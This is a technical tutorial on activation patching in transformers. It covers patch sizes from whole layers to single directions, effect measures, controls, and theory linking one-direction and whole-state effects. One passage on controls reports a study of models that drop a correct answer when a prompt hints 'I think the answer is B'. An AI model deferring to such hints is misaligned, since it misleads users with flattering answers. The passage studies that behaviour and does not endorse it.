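# Activation patching at different sizes: one direction, an attention head or a whole layer

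## What activation patching replaces, from a whole layer to one direction

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for something the network does. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state of one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The copied part can range from everything in one layer to a single component of one vector with thousands of dimensions. The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Much of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models.

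### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text and scores every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token in the text into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the resulting vector at the last token into the scores, called logits. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability. Alpaca, the model Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied in *Interpretability at Scale*, is small by current standards, with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

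Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions through several attention heads that work in parallel (32 per layer in Alpaca). For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the vectors there, and multiplies the sum by a matrix. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. Researchers usually call the intermediate numbers neurons.

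Neither block overwrites its input. Each adds its output to the vector already there, so the vector at a position is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. For one layer and one position:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of all heads + output of the MLP

Each head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can patch it without patching the others. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it.

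### One patch, step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure using a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model stores the information about the landmark, a researcher takes the following steps.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its internal activations. This is the source run.
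2. Choose a site, for example the residual stream after layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. This is the base run. When the computation reaches the chosen site, replace the vector there with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and see whether the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome".

If the patch changes the model's answer to the other landmark's city, the state at that site carried information about the landmark that later layers use to name the city. The patch leaves the earlier layers as they were in the base run, and the other positions at layer 10 keep their activations from the Colosseum prompt. Later layers then compute from this mixed state. The names of two landmarks may split into different numbers of tokens, so the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky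 and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, matches the last token of each corresponding phrase.

A patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" also reflect that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location, but the Eiffel Tower prompt shares these properties, so copying that information changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from a source prompt in Italian would instead show where the model represents the language of the text.

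### The sizes of a patch

The table lists what researchers have patched, ordered roughly from coarse to fine. Sizes are for a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

| What the researcher replaces | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All positions of one layer | The residual stream at every token | 4,096 numbers per token |
| The residual stream at one position | The sum of everything added there so far | 4,096 numbers |
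| The output of one MLP or one head | One term of that sum | 4,096 numbers (a head's output varies in only 64 or 128 dimensions, typically) |
| One neuron | One number inside an MLP | 1 number |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | One entry in a learned dictionary of features | 1 coefficient |
| A subspace | The state's components along k mutually perpendicular directions | k components |
| One direction | The state's component along one unit vector | 1 component |

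A whole-state patch replaces the entire activation at a site, which can be a full layer or the output of one head. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, distinguish sites that all influence of the input must pass through, which they call complete cuts, from sites that some of it can bypass. All positions of one layer form a complete cut, provided the two prompts have the same length and their positions line up. Later layers then receive only source values, so the patched run gives exactly the output of the source run. The final layer's output at the last position is also a complete cut, because only the conversion to logits follows it. A single position in a middle layer is not a complete cut. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's position alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching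 the whole layer, since the other word's activation still came from the base run.

Patching a complete layer therefore has a predictable result and gives little information about where anything happens. Localising it requires smaller patches. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches of the residual stream, then moving to individual components. This order saves runs of the model, because each additional candidate requires another run and Alpaca has 32 layers but 1,024 heads.

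Path patching restricts which later components receive a change. An ordinary patch to an attention head affects every later component, so it cannot distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts only through a later MLP. Because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can replace the head's term in the input to one component and leave it unchanged in the inputs to the others. If the head matters only when its changed output reaches a particular MLP, that MLP mediates the effect. The choice of receiving component is independent of the patch's size, which is how much of the state it changes.

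### Why researchers moved to directions

Layers, heads and neurons are parts of the model as built, so a researcher can go through them one by one. Neurons are the smallest of these parts, but most neurons in language models do not stand for just one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a neuron that does, one in an image classifier that responds only to the colour red. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. A single neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so patching it changes all of these at once.

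The alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes a feature as a direction in activation space, or as a subspace of a few dimensions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a vector with n entries can hold far more than n features this way if only a few of them are active on any given input. Individual neurons are then hard to interpret because each takes part in many features.

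Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network has two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and its task is to answer "true" only when both are true. It has two hidden units, whose values are

p × (0.94, 0.34) + q × (−0.34, 0.94)

The two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. It gets all four cases right.

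Suppose a researcher guesses that the first hidden unit represents p. The base input has p false and q true, and the source input has both true. If the guess is right, copying the first unit from source to base should make p true, and the answer should become "true". Instead the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". The network does represent p, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which spans both units, so a search over neurons alone would have missed it.

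The hypothesis does not cover every representation. Mueller and colleagues cite work that found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. A circle needs two dimensions, so a patch along one direction would transfer at most one of its coordinates. Researchers also cannot test every direction, because there are infinitely many.

### The formula for one direction

Let h_base and h_source be the activations at the same site in the two runs, and let d be a vector of length 1. A single-direction patch replaces h_base with

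h' = h_base + d (d · (h_source − h_base)), with |d| = 1

The dot product measures how far apart the two runs are along d. The patch moves the base activation by that distance along d and leaves every component perpendicular to d unchanged. The vector d must have length 1 because it occurs twice in the formula, so a vector of length 2 would move the activation four times too far.

The network of Geiger and colleagues shows how this differs from a whole-state patch. The base input has p false and q true, and the source input has p true and q false. The difference between the two hidden states is (1.28, −0.60). Its component along d = (0.94, 0.34) is 1.00, so the patch adds d to the base state.

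| Run | Hidden state | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run (p false, q true) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source run (p true, q false) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| Base run with whole-state patch | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| Base run with patch along d | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

The whole-state patch copies both p and q from the source run, so the network answers as it would for the source input. The patch along d copies only p and keeps q from the base run. Both values are then true, and so is the answer. This patch moves the output by 1.28, compared with 0.68 for the whole-state patch, because the source's false q lowers the sum.

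In the last row, the second hidden unit is 1.28, although it was 0.94 in one run and 0.34 in the other. A whole-state patch can only insert a vector that the source run produced, while a patch along one direction combines parts of two vectors into a new one. Here the new vector happens to be the one the network computes when both inputs are true, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In a large model, the result may be a state that no input would produce.

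Patching a subspace replaces the single vector d with a matrix P whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and the patch becomes h' = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base). If the columns span the whole space, this patch replaces the whole state. If P has one column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it replaces one neuron. For this reason, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat patching neurons as a special case of patching subspaces. Features from a sparse autoencoder fit the formula less well because their directions are generally not perpendicular to one another.

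### Where the directions come from

The formula works for any unit vector, including a random one, and Arora and colleagues use random vectors as a baseline. The simplest way to get a meaningful direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for one class of inputs, such as sentences with a singular subject, from the average for the other class. Another way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the class from the activation, and use its weight vector as the direction. Principal component analysis needs no class labels, but it finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which may be unrelated to the property of interest.

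A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to write each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark on facts about cities, people and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16,384 features on 4,096-dimensional activations. They caution that patching through an autoencoder is faithful to the model only to the extent that the autoencoder reconstructs the activation accurately.

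Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the paper with the two-unit network, starts from a random direction, performs the patch, and checks how close the output comes to the answer that the source input calls for. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent and repeats, keeping the model's own weights frozen. Unlike a probe or a difference of means, which depends only on the activations, DAS fits the direction to the effect of the patch, so the size of that effect partly depends on the training objective.

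### How patching differs from ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. This shows whether the model needs the component, but not what it needs it for. In the Colosseum example, an ablated component might matter because it handles the landmark, or because it handles English. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the component may never take in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching mainly because ablation doesn't show what a component is needed for, and to a lesser extent because patching tends to keep the model closer to its usual states.

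Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, h' = h + αv, to push the model towards some behaviour. The formula looks almost the same as the one for a single-direction patch, but in steering the researcher sets the step size α freely, often by trying values until the behaviour changes, while in a patch the two runs fix it at d · (h_source − h_base).

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering vectors much longer than the changes that occur naturally in the models. The steering vector for one task in a Llama model had an effect of 0.82, where 1 is the effect of copying the target activations into all later layers. Steering with a vector of natural size had an effect near zero, and so did patching the target activation into a single layer. A steering vector that works is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction, at that strength,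 to produce the behaviour.

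## How the effect of a patch is measured

A patch changes the probability of every token the model could produce next, and researchers summarize that change as a single number in several ways. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the landmark prompts, with the Colosseum as the base run and the Eiffel Tower as the source run. A and B are different patches into the base run.

| Run | Paris | Rome | All other tokens | Logit difference |
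|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.95 |
| Source run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| Patch A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Patch B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

### Logit difference

The last column is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, which equals the log odds between them:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = ln(P(Paris) / P(Rome))

In the base run, LD is ln(0.10 / 0.70) = −1.95. The effect of a patch is the change in LD, which for patch A is 0.51 − (−1.95) = 2.46. Replacing the whole input with the source input changes LD by 3.89, which is the total effect T.

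When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference (LD) most. The residual stream is a sum, and LD is a nearly linear function of its final value, so a component that adds a fixed vector changes LD by about the same amount whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that favours city names in general.

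A patch can score well on this measure by damaging the model. The base run strongly favours Rome, so any disruption that flattens the probabilities lowers Rome's probability and raises LD. Patch B has the same LD as patch A, but it reduces the probabilities of both answers almost to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer separately.

Some tasks need a small extension of the measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible confidence levels, so it subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original level. For numbers that span several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, because the first token alone may not distinguish the two numbers.

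### Recovery and fractional decrease

A change of 2.46 is large for one prompt pair and small for another, so researchers usually divide it by the total effect:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

Patch A has a recovery of 2.46 / 3.89 = 0.63. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means that it brought LD to its value in the source run. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves such values as they are. This matters when comparing patches of different sizes, because capping recovery at 1 would hide every case in which patching one direction moves the output more than changing the whole input does.

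Dividing the patch effect by the total effect can distort the average recovery when the two runs barely differ. Suppose one pair of runs has a total effect of 4 and a patch effect of 2, and another has a total effect of 0.1 and a patch effect of 0.2. The recoveries are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, even though both effects in the second pair are small. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead divide the mean patch effect by the mean total effect, which here gives 2.2 / 4.1 ≈ 0.54.

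Makelov and colleagues use a different denominator, in what they call the fractional logit difference decrease:

FLDD = 1 − LD_patched / LD_base

For patch A this is 1 − 0.51 / (−1.95), or 126%. An FLDD of 100% means the two answers are equally likely, while a recovery of 100% means the patched run has reached the source run's value. In the landmark example, the source run's value is the base run's with the sign flipped, so FLDD is exactly twice the recovery.

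Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. They patched between this prompt and one with the first two names in the opposite order. The right answer is "Mary" in both, so the total effect is near zero and recovery is useless, which is why they needed the second formula, FLDD. A patch that transfers only the information about name order should make the model answer "John", because that information is wrong for the prompt that receives it. FLDD measures how far the patch moves the model towards that error.

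### Accuracy, and what a threshold hides

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs that give the answer the hypothesis predicts. If a patch should transfer the landmark and the model gives the predicted answer, "Paris", on 80 of 100 pairs, the accuracy is 80%. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a pair as a success when the patched run favours the source's answer over the base's, that is, when LD is above zero. Accuracy therefore ignores how far LD is from zero.

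Suppose ten prompt pairs all have an LD of −2 in the base run and 2 in the source run.

| Patch | Change in LD | Mean recovery | Mean FLDD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.5 on every pair | 0.63 | 125% | 100% |
| D | 8 on every pair | 2.00 | 400% | 100% |
| E | 1 on every pair | 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
| F | 10 on one pair, 0 on nine | 0.25 | 50% | 10% |

Patches C and D have the same accuracy, though D moves the output more than three times as far as C and twice as far as the source input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such cases in practice at the last state before the output. In 1,103 combinations of task and model, a direction trained with distributed alignment search moved the log odds by more than T. In 317 of them, the direction and the whole-state patch both got every test pair right, so their accuracy was the same despite the difference in effect.

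Patch E halves the model's preference on every pair and flips no answers. Makelov and colleagues got a similar result by patching a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average and changed 4.2% of answers. The model normally favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch still matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

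A mean can also be misleading. Patches E and F have the same mean, but F acts on only one pair. Another direction that Makelov and colleagues tested had a mean FLDD of 111.5%, past the point at which the answers are equally likely, but flipped only 45.1% of answers. Reporting the mean together with the percentage of answers flipped, or reporting the full distribution over pairs, avoids this problem.

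A patch can also cause a flip by damaging the model's computation, so *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flip only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30 after the patch. Patch A passes with 0.80, and patch B fails with 0.08.

### Divergence between output distributions

The measures so far look at two answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares complete distributions. For the source run's probabilities P and another run's probabilities Q, it is

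KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q assigns less probability to tokens that P favours. The effect of a patch is the divergence before patching minus the divergence after it. If all other tokens count as one, the base run is 1.17 away from the source run:

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.10) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.70) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.20) = 1.17

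Patch A reduces the divergence to 0.13, an effect of 1.04. Patch B increases it to 1.66, an effect of −0.50. The divergence therefore distinguishes two patches that the logit difference did not. But it also changes with every other change in the output, including those unrelated to the task.

### What a comparison of methods found in 2023

Early studies used different measures of a patch's effect and different ways of altering the prompt, often without comparing them. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared these alternatives on models of up to 6 billion parameters in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

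On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda detected a component using the logit difference that they missed using probability. Two attention heads in GPT-2 Small are known to work against the right answer, so restoring them should lower its probability. But in the altered run that probability was already only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03, a limit that doesn't apply to logits. Zhang and Nanda flagged a head if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so it was missed.

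They also compared two ways of altering the prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. When they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to locate factual knowledge, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the IOI heads that copy the right name gave some evidence for this. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda recommended corrupting prompts by swapping tokens and measuring the effect of a patch with the logit difference.

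### Effects on the output and on an internal reading

A researcher can also measure a patch's effect inside the model, for example by a later head's attention to a word or the output of a linear probe on a later layer. This shows whether the change reached that point. Comparing measurements across layers shows the persistence of the change, which is the fraction that remains.

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied an AI agent that handles customer requests by calling software tools. They trained a probe to read whether the result of one call supplies an input to a later one, then patched the model's state at the earlier call in 80 pairs of runs. They also read the probe at the later call, which they had not patched, because a reading at the patched layer would prove little when the patch directly changes the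 probe's input there. The reading at the later call moved towards the source run by 0.0082, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.0113.

The agent's actual next call did not change in any of the pairs. The signal had travelled through the model, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it to choose a call. It doesn't rule this out either, because the choice of call, like accuracy, changes only when a shift crosses a threshold, and this shift could easily have been too small.

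### Noising and denoising

Patching can copy activations from a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, to a corrupted one, which differs in some key information, or the other way around.

- **Denoising** copies clean activations into the corrupted run. If the original behaviour returns, the patched part was sufficient to restore it.
- **Noising** copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the patched part was necessary to maintain it.

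Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that noising and denoising can give different results. In the first, component C responds only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all the circuit's components. In the second, C responds if either A or B carries the signal. Noising A alone does nothing because B still carries the signal, but denoising A restores the behaviour, so denoising finds all the components of this circuit.

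A patch that restores the behaviour shows sufficiency only in a narrow sense. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of the earlier layers, so copying it can restore the behaviour even though the model normally needs those layers to produce it.

When each prompt has its own clear answer, researchers can patch activations from each prompt into the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this with 160 prompt pairs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two results differ by an interaction term between the patched part and the rest of the model.

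### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under ablation

Patching and ablation can also disagree, even in a very simple model. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network whose parts each add a number to a score, and whose answer depends only on whether the score is positive or negative. Let cᵢ be the contribution of part i. Then

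- patching part i changes the base run's score by cᵢ(source) − cᵢ(base)
- deleting part i changes it by −cᵢ(base)

The first quantity is a difference between two runs and the second is a value in one run, so neither limits the other. In Khemais's numerical example, each part contributes −1/2 in the base run and 1 in the source run, and the base score is −1. With two parts, the results are as follows.

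| Run | First part | Second part | Score | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | negative |
| Source run | 1 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| Base run, first part patched | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | positive |
| Base run, first part deleted | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | negative |

Patching either part moves the score by 3/2 and flips the answer, while ablating either part moves it by 1/2 and leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who only patched would therefore call either part decisive, even though someone who only ablated would call both dispensable. Noising, which here copies one part from the base run into the source run, lowers the score from 2 to 1/2 and also leaves the answer unchanged.

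The opposite disagreement between patching and ablation is just as possible. A part that contributes the same large amount in both runs has no effect when patched but a large effect when ablated. These formulas hold only approximately in real networks, where normalisation and MLPs combine the parts' outputs in ways other than simple addition. Khemais found the first kind of disagreement in a small trained transformer, where patching one site moved the output past the source run's value, but deleting the same site left most answers correct.

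### What a fair comparison between sizes needs

To compare a single-direction patch with a whole-state patch, a researcher has to vary only the size. Both patches must act at the same site, since a direction patched at every token position has more routes to the output than a whole state patched at one position. The researcher must also use the same prompt pairs for both patches and measure their effects in the same unit. Patch A scores 63% in one unit and 126% in another, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable.

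If a method learned its direction from a set of prompt pairs, the comparison needs to use different pairs. Using held-out pairs removes the part of the effect that comes from fitting particular examples, but not a shift that the direction causes on every pair, whatever the origin of that shift.

Finally, a measured effect needs an uncertainty interval. Tanyel and Ayvaz draw test pairs at random with replacement, recompute the mean, and repeat this many times to see how much the mean varies. They draw each pair together with its mirror image, in which base and source are swapped, because the two are not independent. For a comparison between two patch sizes, the relevant interval is for the difference between their effects on the same pairs.

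In a sweep over all 1,024 of Alpaca's heads with 95% intervals, about 51 would appear to have an effect even if none did. Tanyel and Ayvaz correct for these false positives when they count sites.

### Controls

A patch may have a clear effect that almost any patch of that kind would also have, so researchers repeat the experiment with a patch that should not have that effect.

For a set of attention heads, the control is a random set of the same size. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight selected heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes on held-out questions. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

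A random set can contain a part it should exclude. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between two training stages of a model. Some of their random six-layer sets worked about as well as the chosen one, but those sets happened to include a layer with an important head. Twenty new sets that avoided the known layers had little effect.

For a single direction, the usual control is a random unit vector, but this is a weak control because patching along it hardly moves the state. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of a given change along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the change's length. A random vector scaled to the same length as the tested change is a stricter control. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used this control in a steering experiment on a task where the model must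 continue a pattern of arbitrary words. Adding a vector built from the outputs of selected heads raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while adding random vectors of equal length gave 0.5%.

Changing the source prompt helps show what a patch carries. Wessel copied the outputs of certain heads from a prompt with ten examples of a pattern into a prompt with one. In the control, the source prompt followed the same rule with entirely different words. For one of the two rules, accuracy in Llama 3.1-8B was 83% with either source prompt, which suggests these heads carry the rule rather than the words. In the smaller Gemma 2-2B, the control kept only 69% of the effect, so the words mattered too.

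Methods that train a direction also need a control task with arbitrary labels, because training may produce an effect whatever the labels mean. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this control applies to a task as a whole. It can't show how much of a direction's effect the model itself produces at a particular site. They use the whole-state patch at that site for this purpose.

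## How the effect of one direction relates to the effect of the whole state

In the two-unit network, patching one direction moved the output by 1.28, while patching the whole state, which contains that direction, moved it by only 0.68. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out when patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it, and how much larger. Most of their theory uses a first-order approximation, which treats the network after the patched site as if it were linear.

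### The effect as a product

For one site and one pair of prompts, let Δ = h_source − h_base be the difference between the two states. Let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. Each coordinate of w is the change in the log odds per unit change in that coordinate of the state. If a patch adds a small vector v to the state, the log odds change by about w · v.

A whole-state patch moves the state by Δ, and a patch along a unit vector d moves it by d(d · Δ). To first order, their effects are

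- whole state: w · Δ
- one direction: (w · d)(d · Δ)

The factor d · Δ measures how far changing the prompt moves the state along d, and w · d measures how strongly the output responds to movement along d. Patching d has an effect only if both factors are nonzero.

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The components of Δ along them add up to Δ, so

w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … + (w · dₙ)(dₙ · Δ)

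The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. The effect of one direction is therefore larger than the effect of the whole state exactly when the effects of all the other directions add up to a negative number.

The two-unit network's output is the sum of its hidden units, so w is (1, 1) everywhere and the formula is exact. With Δ = (1.28, −0.60), the formula gives the following effects.

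| Direction | d · Δ | w · d | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.94, 0.34), which represents p | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| (−0.34, 0.94), which represents q | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Whole state | | | 0.68 |

The effects of the two directions add up to 0.68, the effect of the whole state.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies the same additivity to larger parts of the model. To first order, the effect of patching an attention block is the sum of the effects of patching its heads. The effects of heads in different layers do not add up this way, because a later head's output depends on the earlier head's output.

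### An excess without a second feature

In the two-unit network, the direction that moved the output back represented a real feature, q. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which no such feature exists. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0). The output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1).

| What the researcher patches | Movement of the state | Effect |
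|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of w, (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between them, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to the halfway one, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The change of prompt doesn't affect the second coordinate. Patching the halfway direction transfers only 0.854 of the change in the first coordinate, but it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, which adds more to the output than is lost from the first. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second coordinate back to where it was.

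A researcher who ranked directions by their effect would put the halfway direction above (1, 0), even though (1, 0) matches the feature exactly. Whenever the whole-state effect is positive, patching one direction can have a larger effect only by moving the state at right angles to Δ, a way in which the two runs do not differ.

If the output responds only to the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect because it changes only the first coordinate. The direction halfway between Δ and w is now (0.707, 0.707). Patching along it moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 1/2. This is the geometry behind the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

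### The largest effect one direction can have

Geometry explains why the halfway direction gives the maximum. A patch along d removes the entire difference between the two runs along d, so the remaining difference between the patched state and the source state is perpendicular to the step the patch made. By Thales' theorem, the patched state then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state. Every point on this sphere is the result of patching some direction.

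To first order, the log odds rise in proportion to how far the state moves in the direction of w, so w can serve as "up". To reach the top of the sphere from the base state, one goes to the centre, which is Δ/2 away, and then up by the radius, |Δ|/2. The bottom lies the same distance below the centre. This gives

- largest effect = (w · Δ + |w||Δ|) / 2
- smallest effect = (w · Δ − |w||Δ|) / 2

In the example with w = (1, 1), these are (1 + 1.414)/2 = 1.207 and (1 − 1.414)/2 = −0.207. The source state is also on the sphere, but it is the highest point only if Δ points in exactly the same direction as w. For any other single pair of prompts, patching some direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

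Patching a subspace of several dimensions also produces a state on this sphere, because the remaining difference is again perpendicular to the step. For one pair, patching a larger subspace therefore cannot have a larger effect than patching the best single direction.

### Many pairs at once

A researcher normally patches the same direction in many pairs, each with its own w and Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz collect these in a matrix M. For each pair, they form the matrix wΔᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ times Δⱼ. They average these matrices over the pairs and then average the result with its transpose. The mean effects are, to first order,

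- one direction: dᵀMd
- whole state: the trace of M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries

In the two-dimensional example with w = (1, 1), wΔᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), so M has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). The trace of M is 1, which is the effect of patching the whole state.

The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and the mean effect along each is its eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The mean effect of a direction can take any value from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest, λ₁. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the best direction has a larger mean effect than the whole state exactly when the other eigenvalues add up to less than zero. For a subspace of k dimensions, the mean effect lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.

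Computing M takes one gradient and one difference of states per pair, so a researcher can find the whole range before training a direction and then see where a trained direction falls in it.

With many pairs, the best single direction need not have a larger mean effect than the whole state. Suppose that w and Δ are both (1, 0) in one pair and both (0, 1) in another. The whole-state effect is 1 in each pair, but M has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so every direction has a mean effect of 1/2. The direction that gives the full effect in one pair has no effect in the other. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found, in the IOI task with twenty different names, that even the best single direction had a smaller effect than the whole state in every model they tested.

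### Why a complete cut gives exactly T

The whole-state effect at a complete cut, such as all positions of one layer, exactly equals the total effect T for every pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a short proof.

1. After the cut, the network computes its output only from the states at the cut and from things that both runs share, namely the weights, the position numbers and the attention mask.
2. The patch gives every state at the cut its value from the source run.
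3. The rest of the network then performs the same computation as in the source run, so it produces the same output.
4. The effect of the patch is this output minus the base run's output, which is the definition of T.

This result has a precedent in causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) expresses through interchange interventions. In mediation terms, the cut completely mediates the input's effect, so the indirect effect through the cut equals the total effect.

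For a whole layer, the first step holds only if the prompts have equal length, because otherwise the position numbers and the mask differ between the runs. For the final layer's output at the last position, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the readout, the step holds even if the lengths differ, because the final normalisation and the conversion to logits don't use other positions.

The first step fails for a single position in a middle layer, because later layers also read the other positions. The effect can then be smaller than T, as in the movie review with two changed words.

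The effect can also be larger than T. In the model Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at both changed words of such reviews and got 120% of T at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. The positions of a layer are perpendicular parts of one long vector, so to first order their effects add up to T, just as the effects of directions add up to the whole. Patching only some positions has an effect larger than T when patching the rest would move the output in the opposite direction. Effects larger than T seem to be uncommon, since they occurred in only one of the seven models in this experiment.

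An effect above T therefore means different things at different sites. No whole-state patch can produce such an effect at a complete cut, but one might at a single position. To interpret a direction's effect at a single position, the researcher has to measure the whole-state effect there and compare the two.

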